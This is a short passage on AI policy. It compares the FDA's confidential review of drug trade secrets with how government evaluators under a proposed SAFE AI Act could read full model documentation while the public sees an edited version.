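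Drug regulators have the same problem with trade secrets, such as manufacturing details. The FDA reads them in full, keeps them confidential and publishes much of its own reasoning when it approves a drug. Government evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act proposes could do the same for AI. An official with the power to block the model would then have read the full version, though the public would still see an edited one.
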